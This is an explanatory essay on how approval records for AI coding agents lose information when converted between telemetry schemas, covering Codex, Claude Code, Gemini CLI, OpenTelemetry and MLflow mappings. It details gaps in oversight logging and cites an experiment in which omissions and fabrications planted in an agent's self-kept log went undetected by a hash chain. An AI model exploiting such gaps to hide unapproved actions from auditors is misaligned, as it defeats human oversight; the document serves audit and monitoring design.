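# How AI agent audit records lose meaning when they pass between schemas

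## What an agent's audit record has to say, and how conversion changes it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out through other software. A coding agent fixing a bug may read files, change some of them, run the tests and send the result to a shared code repository. Each use of other software is a tool call. Some tool calls do irreversible harm, such as deleting a customer table or emailing a contract to the wrong firm, so companies require approval before they run. An approval is a decision to allow one action or a class of actions. It may come from a person, a second program that reviews requests, or a rule that somebody wrote months earlier.

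*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the run and after it. They do this using audit records, which are stored entries meant to show who did what, when and on whose authority. Agents also produce telemetry, data a program sends out about its own running, which engineers collect mainly for monitoring and debugging. An investigator who finds no proper audit record has to rely on the telemetry.

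An audit record follows a schema, a set of fields with the values that each field may hold. One vendor's schema might have a field for the decision, with the values "allow" and "deny". Another's might have only a field for the outcome, with "success" and "error". Converting a record from the first schema to the second requires a set of rules called a mapping, and whoever writes the rules has to choose what "allow" becomes. If it becomes "success", a command that was allowed but crashed will be recorded as a success.

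### From the agent to the auditor

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent running under the account of a developer, Ortiz, is about to delete an old test database. A standing rule permits deletions in the test environment, so the agent's software runs the command immediately, while Ortiz is at lunch.

The agent's software writes the first version of the record, called the source record. It contains the time, the command, Ortiz's account, and the fact that a rule allowed the deletion. If the software follows the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, it records the tool call as a span, one timed step in a trace of the whole run. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system of this kind in which each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request between agents has to join the logs first. At this stage, the agent's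 developers read the record.

The records then go to a collector. OpenTelemetry's own *Architecture* document describes the collector as a program that receives telemetry, processes it and exports it to several destinations. Operations staff configure it, and nobody normally reads records there, but a processing step can change them by removing fields to save storage or protect privacy.

The collector sends the record to a monitoring product, often another company's, which stores it in its own schema. Developers and operations staff read it on dashboards to see how long the command took or whether it failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that common field names remove the need for a separate translation between each pair of tools. But two tools can both record that a model call took place without either storing enough to reconstruct what the call changed.

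The last reader is an auditor, or a regulator where the law requires logs, who may see only an export from the monitoring product. In the invented case, the export has columns for the account (Ortiz), the command and the status ("approved"). Every value is accurate, but an auditor would naturally conclude, wrongly, that Ortiz approved the deletion.

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), users need an audit record to show the consequential steps and the current state, developers need detailed trajectories and errors, and auditors need policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. A schema designed for developers may have no field for what auditors need, so that information can be lost in conversion. The Singapore Consensus gives responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software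 that hands work to the agents. That operator may have no control over how a monitoring vendor maps records from one schema to another.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, and that a separate audit store keep them. They argue that an agent recording its own actions can produce useful telemetry, but can't on its own give a third party evidence that nobody can later disown.

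### What a full approval record contains

Ordinary logging rules do not require enough detail about approvals. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a copy of a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which individuals or entities were involved. An approver would count as one of those individuals, but the control does not require the record to distinguish the approver from the person who started the agent, or to show whether a person or a rule gave the approval. *Auditable Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a dashboard with prompts and tool names but no approval events can still fail an audit.

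A full approval record has six parts: the approver's identity, the kind of approver, the exact action, how long and how widely the approval holds, the policy in force, and the time.

An audit record needs separate fields for the approver's identity and the kind of approver. The account name "Ortiz" is the same whether Ortiz clicked a button, wrote a standing rule, or set up an automated reviewer that answers under that account. The field for kind has four possible values: person, automated reviewer, standing rule, or unknown. Existing coding agents have their own lists of values, which a conversion has to map to these four.

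The exact action means the command with its arguments, since the tool's name alone doesn't show what the agent did with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why with a constructed teaching example. A firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email that has an attachment. For one email, the firm's authorization server, which is separate from the agent, holds a grant that records the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment. A signed-in user approved the grant four seconds before the mail gateway delivered the matching email. For a second email, the agent's log holds only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under the same user's account. The first email meets the policy, but the second violates it, assuming the server's log is complete, because no grant ties the user's decision to that recipient and file.

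An approval may cover one command, every similar command until the session ends, or everything a tool can do from now on. In Zhao's case, a person can approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant, which is fine as long as the record shows which documents the grant covers. The record needs the policy's version as well as its name, because an auditor who applies this month's rule to last month's action may get a wrong answer. The time matters mostly for showing that the approval came before the action.

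One of the sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz comes fairly close to containing what an agent's audit record needs. It covers a user extending an agent's calendar access from reading to writing, and it contains the old scope, the new scope, the trigger (a user approval), the user's identifier and the time. It has no expiry time or policy version, and it doesn't identify a particular calendar entry. However, the field names are placeholders, and other samples in the draft do include an expiry time.

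Even a complete record leaves one thing out of reach. As Zhao notes, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood.

### Kinds of loss

A mapping can damage an approval record in several ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of loss | Source record | Converted record |
|---|---|---|
| Field dropped | approver: Ortiz | no approver field |
| Values merged | "approved by person" and "approved by rule" | "approved" for both |
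| Default invented | approver kind left blank | approver kind: person |
| Meaning widened | may edit one settings file | may edit files |
| Meaning narrowed | may edit any file in the project | may edit one settings file |
| Link broken | command carries the approval's number | command and approval both present, number gone |

Some of these changes are worse than others. After a dropped field or a merged value, the auditor knows less, but what remains is true. An invented default puts a false statement in the record. So does a widened permission, because the record then shows permission to edit any file, which nobody gave. A narrowed permission makes legitimate edits look like violations.

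Broken links are easy to overlook because every record arrives otherwise intact. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) give an example in which one agent works under two delegations (separate grants of authority to act on someone's behalf) at the same time. It leaves six log entries from Drive, Slack and Confluence, with no field for the delegation. All 64 ways to divide the six entries between the two delegations fit these logs, so a reader cannot tell from them under whose authority the agent posted its Slack message. Mishra and Sharad offer two of these divisions, by trace and by tool, but they are the same division, because the three entries in one trace are also the three Drive entries. Their conclusion that the logs are ambiguous still holds, since it is true of all 64 divisions.

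A loss is flagged if the converted record shows that something was lost, and silent otherwise. Suppose a mapping has no rule for the approver kind "escalated", which makes it an unmapped value. The output could be "unmapped: escalated", which flags the loss, or just "approved", which hides it. An auditor who sees the flag knows to check the source record, but has no reason to check after a silent loss. Mishra and Sharad describe the same problem with delegation identifiers. Unless the schema defines what a missing identifier means, an auditor can't distinguish "not delegated" from "telemetry missing".

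Going back to the source record helps only if the fact is there, since no mapping can supply a fact that was never recorded. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that agent frameworks differ substantially in which signals they surface, transform or suppress, even under one common schema. Other facts are recorded, but on weak evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the running software logged from what a person or model inferred afterwards, and ranks an agent's reports about itself as the weakest evidence. If a mapping keeps "Approver: person" but drops its origin, a reader cannot tell whether the software logged it, a person or model inferred it, or the agent reported it.

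Tamper-proofing does not fill such gaps. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which exposes later edits to a log, caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. An auditor also should not treat every gap as an offence. In a case Zhao constructed, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the authorization server's log, and one email from that hour has no grant on file. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" because the grant may have existed.

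### A test for what survives

Every mapping loses some information, and much of what it loses doesn't matter to anyone. An auditor needs to know whether a particular question can still be answered after the mapping. It can be only if any two source records that the mapping makes identical have the same answer to that question. In symbols, with M for the mapping and Q for the question, Q(a) = Q(b) whenever M(a) = M(b), where a and b can be single records or whole files of them.

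Database theorists call this condition view determinacy. Fan, Geerts and Zheng (2012) prove in *View Determinacy for Preserving Selected Information in Data Transformations* that a question meets this condition exactly when some procedure can recover its answer from the converted data alone. A procedure that sees only converted data must give the same answer whenever those data are the same, so any question it can answer meets the condition. Conversely, if identical converted data always go with one answer, a table that lists the answer for each possible converted file is such a procedure. Zhao applies the same reasoning to agent audits. If two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, any sound rule must return "undecidable".

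Suppose a company has 1,000 approvals on file. People gave 120 of them, an automated reviewer gave 380 and standing rules gave 500, so the human share is 12%. A mapping turns all three approver kinds into the single value "approved", and no other field identifies the kind of approver. The converted file would be the same if people had given all 1,000 approvals or none of them. The human share could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and no analysis of the converted file can narrow that range.

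The same mapping still preserves whether the action was allowed. If it turns every refusal into "denied", the labels "approved" and "denied" correctly separate actions that had permission, whoever gave it, from actions that did not. An engineer who uses the monitoring product to look for blocked actions will find nothing wrong with this mapping and will have no reason to report a fault.

If a slightly finer mapping labels approvals by people "manual" and all others "automatic", an auditor can still tell that people gave 12% of the approvals, but the automated reviewer's share could be anything from 0 to 88%. Even after the cruder mapping, the auditor could recover the 12% from other records, such as a complete log from a separate authorization server showing 120 approvals by signed-in people.

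Passing the test does not guarantee a correct reading. A mapping could swap two labels, so that "person" becomes "rule" and "rule" becomes "person". No two different records become identical, so an auditor who has the mapping can undo the swap and answer every question the original records could answer. Without the mapping, the auditor will report that people gave 500 approvals that were originally labeled "rule".

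If a mapping converts one value at a time, anyone can run the test by hand by listing the source values that share a target value and checking whether the answer differs among them. Mappings that combine several tables are harder to test. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015) proves that no general procedure for the test exists, even for conjunctive queries, a basic class of database query that selects and joins rows. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more limited class that a program can check. In this class, the mapping may only drop fields or filter out records, the question may not join a table to itself, and the filter conditions must be fairly simple. Some of what a collector does seems to fall within those limits.

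Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested a case similar to the 1,000-approval example. They built 312 agent traces and planted a fault in 216 of them: an early step picks a reference to the wrong record, and the error takes effect only several steps later. Five language models then judged whether each run contained a fault and, if so, at which step it began. With full traces, the models found the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu also cut the traces down to fields with direct, generic counterparts in OpenTelemetry or in OpenInference, a related set of conventions for AI applications. With the reduced traces, the models still detected faults almost perfectly, scoring 99.5% to 100% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, but none found the right starting step in more than 0.5% of cases. Zhu and Pu made their own conservative selection of fields, and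 much of the evidence for the planted faults was in the content they removed. The figures are therefore better evidence that models can detect a fault but fail to locate where it began than of how much information a typical company loses.

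## How coding agents record who approved an action

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that developers run mainly in a terminal. All three can export OpenTelemetry records of their tool calls, but the export is off by default. The records show whether a tool call was approved, but the products differ in how much they record about who or what approved it. All three have also changed their labels, so even two records from the same product may not mean the same thing.

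### The fields and their values

Claude Code logs a tool_decision event each time it decides whether a tool call may run. The event has a decision, either "accept" or "reject", and a source, which has six possible values. Anthropic's documentation defines the source values as follows for interactive sessions, where a person is at the terminal.

| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| config | Settings, a saved rule or an earlier session grant decided, without a prompt |
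| hook | A hook, which is a check that the company or developer added, decided |
| user_temporary | A person chose "Yes" once, or allowed file reads or edits for the rest of the session |
| user_permanent | A person chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule |
| user_reject | A person chose "No" |
| user_abort | A person closed the prompt without answering |

The value "config" can mean that the decision came from project settings, a rule in the developer's own settings, company policy, a command-line flag, the current permission mode, or Anthropic's judgment that the tool is inherently safe. Anthropic states that the event doesn't show which of these applied. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the company's security team set the rule or the developer did.

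"Hook" is ambiguous in a different way, because a hook can be an ordinary script, a prompt to a model, an agent, or a request to a web service. The decision could come from a fixed rule, an automated reviewer, or a person if the web service forwards the question to one. Claude Code logs each configured hook and its type at the start of a session. If every hook that can grant permission is a script, the auditor at least knows that no model made the decision inside Claude Code.

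Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which covers Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app, lists the same six values without defining them.

Codex also has a tool_decision event that records a decision and its source. The decision values it has used are "approved", "approved_for_session", "denied" and "abort". The source was "user" or "config" until March 2026, when OpenAI added "automated_reviewer". According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer is itself a Codex agent, whose narrower job is to decide whether a particular action should cross the boundary of the sandbox, which limits what the main agent can reach. A company can replace the reviewer's policy. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives the setting that sends eligible requests to the reviewer instead of the user.

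Gemini CLI has no source field. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists a single event for each tool call, with a decision of "accept", "reject", "auto_accept" or "modify". Every record also includes the approval mode at the time and, if the user has signed in, their email address. The mode can help an auditor guess why a call went ahead without a prompt, but the event doesn't show whether a person or a policy rejected a call.

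None of the three products documents a separate field for the approver's identity. They record the account that ran the session, so an auditor has to assume that whoever answered a prompt was the account's owner. None lists a policy version in the decision event either.

Gemini CLI puts the tool's arguments in the same event as the decision, so the event shows the exact action. Claude Code leaves the arguments out unless an administrator turns on a setting for tool details. Without that setting, any tool from an outside server that the company connected itself appears only as "mcp_tool", so an auditor can't tell which tool the decision was about. A permission decision in Claude Code can also rewrite the arguments. The decision event may then differ from the later result event, and an auditor who wants to know what actually ran should use the result event.

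### Standing approvals

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to run the test command and not to ask about it again, and the agent then runs it 40 more times. In an interactive session, the first record has the source "user_permanent" and the 40 later ones have "config". In a non-interactive run, or in a program that uses the Agent SDK (Anthropic's library for building on Claude Code), all 41 records have "user_permanent". The developer made one decision in either case, but an auditor who reads "user_permanent" as "a person approved this call" will count 1 human approval in the interactive session and 41 in the other.

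The same applies to approvals that last for one session, with "user_temporary" in place of "user_permanent". It applies to refusals too. A rule that blocks a command produces "config" in an interactive session, but "user_reject" in a non-interactive run if the rule is in the developer's personal settings.

Saved rules make the problem worse because they outlast the session. By Anthropic's definitions, a nightly job could write "user_permanent" records because of a rule the developer saved months earlier. A mapping from Claude Code therefore has to use the session type as well as the source value. Cowork marks its records as "non-interactive". If it follows the same convention as Claude Code, its "user_permanent" records include calls for which nobody saw a prompt, but Anthropic's Cowork page doesn't settle this.

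The interactive convention is probably better for audits, because a "user" value then always means that a person answered a prompt about that call. Its weakness is that Anthropic documents no field linking the later "config" records to the prompt where the developer agreed.

OpenAI's one-line description of the Codex event doesn't make clear whether later calls covered by a session approval are recorded as "user" or "config". Google's page lists "auto_accept" without defining it. The name suggests a call that ran without a prompt, but the value might also be recorded when a person chooses to allow all later calls.

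A conversion also shouldn't turn an approval "for this session" into a "permanent" one, or the reverse. Suppose Ortiz, the developer from the earlier example, lets Codex run a database migration for the rest of Monday's session, and the conversion records this approval as permanent. On Thursday a fault lets the agent run the same migration without permission. The auditor finds Monday's approval, which looks valid, and passes the run. If a permanent approval were instead recorded as lasting only for Monday's session, a legitimate run on Thursday would look like a violation.

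Claude Code already uses "user_temporary" for both a single "Yes" and permission to read or edit files until the session ends. A run of edits marked "config" right after a "user_temporary" record suggests that the person chose the longer option, but an unrelated rule could produce the same pattern.

### Matching the three vocabularies

The table below matches the values by what happened. "Unclear" means that the vendor's description of the event doesn't settle which value applies.

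| What happened | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person allows one call | approved, user | accept, user_temporary | accept |
| Person allows calls for the session | approved_for_session, user | accept, user_temporary (file reads and edits) | unclear |
| Person allows calls permanently | none of the four decisions | accept, user_permanent | unclear |
| Later call under a person's standing approval | unclear | accept, config if interactive; otherwise the original user value | probably auto_accept |
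| Company setting allows the call | approved, config | accept, config | probably auto_accept |
| Automated reviewer allows the call | approved, automated_reviewer (since 19 March 2026) | accept, hook, if the reviewer is a hook | unclear |
| Person changes the call, then lets it run | no value | no value | modify |
| Person refuses | denied, user | reject, user_reject | reject |
| Person closes the prompt | perhaps abort | reject, user_abort | unclear |
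| Company setting refuses | denied, config | reject, config | probably reject |

No row matches exactly across all three products. Even in the first row, "user_temporary" covers everything that Codex's "approved" with the source "user" covers, and more. Converting the Codex pair to "user_temporary" is therefore accurate but less specific. Converting "user_temporary" to the Codex pair requires guessing whether the person approved one call or a whole session of calls.

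Anthropic defines "user_abort" as closing the prompt without an answer. In non-interactive runs, it also covers interrupting the agent while a request is pending. Codex's "abort" may not cover the same events, since a person could also abort a run to refuse firmly. A mapping should treat the two as equivalent only after checking how Codex uses the term.

Gemini CLI's "modify" has no counterpart in the other two lists. Suppose the agent proposes deleting two folders, and the user edits the command to delete only one. Converting "modify" to "accept" makes it look as if the user approved deleting both. For file edits, Gemini CLI can also record how many lines the model and the user each added and removed, so an investigator with the source record can see how much the user changed.

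There is another reason automated reviews are hard to match to the actions they cover. Gemini CLI records the verdicts of ConSeca, its security checker, in a separate event with a decision, an optional reason and an optional tool name. Google lists no identifier for the individual tool call in that event. If ConSeca checks two similar commands in one session, an auditor has to pair the verdicts with the commands by their times.

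### When a label changes

On 19 March 2026 OpenAI changed the source that Codex records for approvals by its automated reviewer. According to the commit message in *codex-otel*, the part of Codex that exports telemetry, the source for these approvals is now "automated_reviewer". It is still "user" for direct approvals by users and "config" for approvals by configuration. The reviewer seems to have existed already, since a lower-numbered pull request by the developer charley-oai concerns sending approval requests either to the user or to the reviewer, which OpenAI internally calls "guardian".

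The message doesn't include the value that the reviewer's approvals had before. It was presumably "user" or "config", the only values Codex documented. A plausible guess is "user", because the reviewer answers requests that would otherwise go to a person.

At a hypothetical team, people approve 40 tool calls each week, the automated reviewer approves 60 and configuration approves 200. When the team upgrades Codex, the weekly counts in its records change, even though people, the reviewer and configuration each still approve as many calls as before.

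| Records | user | config | automated_reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, if reviewer approvals carried "user" | 100 | 200 | none |
| Old version, if reviewer approvals carried "config" | 40 | 260 | none |
| New version | 40 | 200 | 60 |

If the old value was "user", the count of human approvals was too high before the upgrade. A chart of that count falls from 100 to 40 on the day of the upgrade, and a manager may wrongly conclude that developers have stopped checking the agent's work. If the old value was "config", the count of human approvals is correct throughout, but approvals attributed to configuration appear to fall by 60.

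Some analysts may count every source other than "config" as human, which was reasonable when there were only two values. After the upgrade, that query returns 100 for this team, including 60 from the automated reviewer. A mapping written only for "user" and "config" has no rule for "automated_reviewer", and its author may not have known to expect the new value. The May 2026 copy of OpenAI's configuration page, from two months after the change, still described the event as showing "config vs user".

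Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, gives a query for all shell commands that users approved in the last 24 hours. It selects records with the decision "approved" and the source "user". A window of 24 hours avoids the problem if every developer has a recent version of Codex, but anyone who extends the window back past the upgrade may collect the reviewer's approvals as well. The query also leaves out "approved_for_session", so it would miss a person's decision to allow commands for a whole session. (Vaughan calls the field "decision_source", whereas OpenAI's commit message calls it "source", so the query may need adapting anyway.)

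Vaughan also sensibly recommends storing these events where nobody can alter them. The old label will remain in those records, so the company needs a separate note of when its meaning changed.

An auditor should divide the records by Codex version, which OpenAI includes in each event's metadata, rather than by the date of the commit, because developers upgrade at different times. The metadata also includes approval settings. If these show whether automatic review was on, the auditor could at least pick out the older sessions in which the reviewer might have acted. To find out what the old value was, someone could install a version from early March, let the reviewer approve a harmless command and look at the exported record. This should be fairly easy because Codex is open source.

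Anthropic has made a similar correction. A permission request in Claude Code can fail, for example because the program that should answer it returns an invalid result. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded such a failure as "user_reject", even though no user had refused. It now records "config", which is an improvement but still attributes a technical failure to the settings. The label "unknown" would be more accurate. The same version changed the label for interrupting a non-interactive run during a permission request from "user_reject" to "user_abort". A company that counts refusals by users may see the number fall after upgrading, even if its developers behave as before.

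Gemini CLI's list of decision values has also grown. Google added the decision to tool-call logs in June 2025, as context for the field showing whether a call succeeded. The commit described it as the user's decision, with the values "accept", "reject" and "modify". Older documentation lists the same three values and marks the field as optional, but doesn't explain how calls that needed no prompt were logged. Before Google added "auto_accept", those calls may have been logged with "accept" or with no decision, so an "accept" in an old log may not mean that a person approved the call.

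### Differences between logs and traces

Even within one product, the approval can appear in one kind of telemetry but not another. A log is a series of separate events. Engineers usually open a trace instead to find out why a run was slow.

Codex used to be able to send approval events to both logs and traces. owenlin0 (2026), in *feat(otel): safe tracing*, explains why OpenAI stopped this. OpenAI's security staff use the logs, which deliberately include tool arguments, tool outputs and sometimes what users typed. Its engineers use traces to study delays when they run Codex on their own machines, and don't need that content. But the library Codex uses for telemetry has one interface for both, so turning on trace export could send out sensitive material that a developer had meant only for the logs.

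The change, which OpenAI merged on 6 March 2026, routed logs and traces separately. It removed prompts, tool arguments and outputs, email addresses, account identifiers and machine names from exported traces. It also removed the general tool_decision events. Traces kept durations, counts, sizes, statuses and a summary of where each tool came from. OpenAI's later description of the module separates events that must stay in the logs from events that are safe to attach to traces.

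Privacy is a good reason to leave out prompts and outputs, but a weaker reason to leave out approvals. The values "approved" and "config" reveal almost nothing about a user's data, so a reduced event with only those two values would probably have been safe. A company that kept only Codex traces can see that a command ran for four seconds, but it has no decision event showing who or what allowed it. If its older traces contained approval events, their disappearance in March 2026 doesn't mean approvals stopped.

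OpenAI relies on the logs for its own investigations. *Running Codex safely* describes an AI agent that helps OpenAI's security team with alerts about unusual behavior by Codex. The agent reads the user's original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results, then passes its analysis to the security team for review. Someone with only the traces could not do the same analysis.

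Google's documentation similarly lists the decision in Gemini CLI's tool-call log and in a metric that counts tool calls, but not among the standard attributes for spans. The metric gives only totals, such as how many calls to one tool had "auto_accept", so it can't show which call a person approved.

Claude Code's optional traces use a span named "blocked_on_user" for the time a tool call waits for a permission decision and another span for its execution. According to Anthropic, every tool call has both spans, which would include calls that a rule allowed immediately. If so, a mapping that treats the first span's name as evidence that a person answered a prompt would record human approvals that never happened.

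Older versions of Claude Code didn't always link log events to traces correctly. Programs that start Claude Code can pass it a trace identifier so that its events join the program's own trace. Before version 2.1.214, an event produced while Claude Code was handling a permission prompt could carry the identifier of the calling program's span instead of that of the span for the user's request. Before version 2.1.212, some events carried no trace identifier. An auditor with older records can still match a decision to its result through the identifier that Claude Code gives each tool call. Anthropic's list of fields for Cowork doesn't include that identifier, so an auditor of Cowork records may have to rely on the prompt's identifier, the tool name and the order of events.

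A user of Claude Code 2.1.42 reported a bigger gap. The software exported both the decision event and the result event in interactive sessions, but only the result event in non-interactive runs. The user rated the impact as low because the result event repeats the decision and its source. It does so for calls that ran, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code writes no result event for a rejected call. If version 2.1.42 behaved the same way, refusals in non-interactive runs left neither event.

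Anthropic now defines the decision event's values for non-interactive runs, including refusals, which suggests that the gap has closed, though the documentation doesn't mention a fix. claudekit's summary of version 2.1.161 lists a fix that may be related. Claude Code had been silently dropping log events, including decisions, that came before telemetry had finished starting up. A lack of refusals in non-interactive logs from the older versions is therefore not evidence that there were none.

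Anthropic's page lists "reject" as a possible decision on Cowork's result event, which contradicts the Claude Code documentation if the two products work the same way. A company that counts refusals in Cowork should check both events and avoid counting the same refusal twice.

Claude Tag lets people call on Claude in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic warns that Claude works under an identity shared by the whole organization in these sessions, so the user fields do not show which member tagged it. A converter that copies the user's email address into an "approver" column could record the same shared identity, or nothing, for every request in the channel. Administrators can add a label to Claude Code's metrics that marks sessions from Slack, and the events include a session identifier that can be used to find the transcript. To find out who made a request, an investigator would probably have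 to start from that transcript or the Slack channel.

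## Converting agent traces between monitoring products

A company that uses agents from several vendors usually wants to monitor them all in one product. The vendors' software uses different names for the same things, so the product translates each incoming trace into its own schema. These translations cover spans, but coding agents mostly record approvals in logs, so approvals are often missing from the spans before translation starts. Spans do contain other facts an auditor may need, such as which model ran, who the user was, and whether a person or a program checked the output.

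### OpenTelemetry's conventions and OpenInference

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for the parts of a span and rules for using them. Each span has an operation name, such as "chat" for a request to a model, "execute_tool" for a tool call or "invoke_agent" for a run of an agent. OpenTelemetry calls a span's fields attributes, and most of their names begin with "gen_ai". For a tool call, the attributes include the tool's name and the call's identifier, arguments and result.

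OpenInference is a rival to OpenTelemetry's conventions, maintained by Arize, a company that makes monitoring products for AI. It is the older of the two, according to *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, an open-source project for running software across many machines. OpenInference sorts spans into eleven kinds, including LLM (a call to a language model), TOOL, AGENT, GUARDRAIL and EVALUATOR. Many of its names have direct counterparts in OpenTelemetry, such as "tool.parameters" for a tool call's arguments, which OpenTelemetry calls "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments". Arize expects the two sets to converge once OpenTelemetry's is stable.

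Vendors disagree about whether OpenTelemetry's conventions are stable yet. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, describes the core attributes for chat as "Stable / Release Candidate" and safe to use in permanent dashboards. Greptime (2026), a database company, wrote in May that names and structures may still change and that OpenTelemetry had published no timeline for stabilizing them.

OpenTelemetry's own pages support Greptime's account. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a copy from the spring of 2026, marks the agent spans as "Development". It also marks the requested model and the token counts as "Development", though OpenObserve lists them as stable. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the AI conventions on 5 May, and its notice on the old site, *Moved*, directs readers there. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*,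 an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that on 21 August the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release.

Unstable field names cause trouble for converters because old and new names are in use at the same time. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep sending the old names by default, and to send the new ones only if the user opts in. Two up-to-date programs can therefore use different names for the same information. The field for the model's provider used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name", so a converter has to look for both.

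Some of the values also changed. The AI developer xAI was "xai" under the old attribute and is "x_ai" under the new one. Arize's published mapping converts "x_ai" to the provider "xai" but has no rule for the old value, "xai". It copies any value without a rule into a different field, "llm.system", and leaves the provider empty. If Arize's software follows its published table, a count of model calls by provider will miss xAI calls from programs that still use the old value.

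### No standard field for an approval

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list on the old site, has no entry for an approval, an approver or the policy that permitted an action. TinyFish argues that the conventions lack these because they are written for developers looking for bugs. Wang's August survey of the new repository covers planning, memory, tool execution and evaluation results, and mentions no convention for approvals either.

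The closest match for an approval in OpenTelemetry's list is a set of attributes for evaluations, with labels such as "pass" and "fail". Evaluations are for rating the quality of an output. If a developer stored approvals there, an auditor who found "pass" on a deletion wouldn't know whether somebody had permitted it in advance or had only checked afterwards that it worked. Business Tech Navigator also lists an attribute called "gen_ai.tool.status", but OpenTelemetry's list doesn't contain it.

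In the OpenTelemetry GitHub issue *Proposal*, slovingu8688-beep asked for a standard event to record decisions made before an action runs. The main purpose was to let a company prove that its agent considered an action and didn't carry it out. Ordinary spans can't show this because there is nothing to time.

OpenInference doesn't fill the gap, since Arize's summary of its attributes lists no field for a person's decision to allow a tool call. Its GUARDRAIL span records a check of a model's input or output for safety, policy or compliance, so it could cover some automated reviews.

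A company can add its own attribute, such as "approver_kind", to its spans. But no converter has a standard rule for it, so the company has to check that it survives each conversion.

### What MLflow's tables merge

MLflow is an open-source platform for developing and monitoring AI applications. Its *Attribute Mapping Reference* gives conversion tables for ten source formats, including OpenTelemetry, OpenInference and the formats of several competing products. To display spans correctly whatever software produced them, MLflow fills in a few of its own fields for each span: the span type, inputs, outputs, token counts, and the model's name and provider.

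At least four of the mergers in these tables make a question unanswerable from MLflow's own fields.

| Source | MLflow | Question the MLflow field can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laminar: EVALUATOR, HUMAN_EVALUATOR, EVALUATION | EVALUATOR | Did a person judge the output? |
| Laminar: LLM, CACHED | LLM | Did a model run, or did the program reuse an earlier answer? |
| OpenTelemetry: requested model, responding model | model name | Did the provider run the model that the company asked for? |
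| OpenTelemetry: create_agent, invoke_agent | AGENT | Did this step set up an agent or run one? |

Laminar, the source in the first two rows, is another monitoring product. Suppose a company has promised a regulator that its staff will check 50 of an agent's answers each week. The staff record their checks in Laminar as HUMAN_EVALUATOR, and an automated script records its own as EVALUATOR. In MLflow, both types become EVALUATOR, so 50 checks by the script would look the same as 50 checks by people. Evaluations, unlike approvals, usually come after the output, but merging the kinds of evaluator loses the same information as merging the kinds of approver.

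Merging CACHED with LLM makes it harder to find the cause of an error. Suppose a company tells its agent on Tuesday not to quote prices, and the agent quotes one on Wednesday. The program may have reused an answer from Monday, in which case the company should empty the cache, or the model may have generated a new answer despite the instruction. The MLflow type is LLM in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which happened.

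OpenTelemetry records both the model that the program requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that generated the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". MLflow maps both names to one field and doesn't specify which takes precedence. An auditor who sees only the requested name can't tell whether the provider ran a different model, while one who sees only the name of the model that ran can't tell whether the company had requested it. This would matter to a company that has tested and approved only one version of a model.

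Merging fields is sometimes harmless. For example, MLflow puts chat messages and tool arguments into the same `inputs` field, but the span type still shows whether the span was a model request or a tool call.

Conversion can also obscure which user was directing the agent at each step. OpenTelemetry can attach a user's identifier to each span, but MLflow moves it to the trace as a whole. For example, Ortiz might start a run and a colleague, Lee, might take over halfway through and tell the agent to publish the result. If the program labels each span with the current user, the source trace shows that Lee was in charge at the time of publication. MLflow's trace-level field holds only one user, and MLflow doesn't document what happens when the spans name different users. An auditor who relies on that field might attribute the whole run to Ortiz.

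Voice agents raise a similar problem. MLflow gives the type UNKNOWN both to LiveKit spans that contain a transcript of the user's speech and to spans for text-to-speech, which turns the agent's words into audio. It puts the text of both in the inputs field. If the text is "yes, cancel the order", a reader can't tell from the type and inputs whether the customer or the agent said it. The span's name or original attributes might identify the speaker, if they are still there.

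MLflow's table for OpenTelemetry also has no rule for "retrieval" or "invoke_workflow", which are both in OpenTelemetry's list of operations. MLflow doesn't state what type spans for these operations receive.

MLflow's developers anticipated at least one conversion error. In the VoltAgent framework, a model call or tool call inherits the label "agent" in its "entity.type" field from the agent that made it. MLflow therefore checks "span.type" first, which describes the step itself. If it checked "entity.type" first, it would convert tool calls to AGENT spans, and any count of tool calls would miss them.

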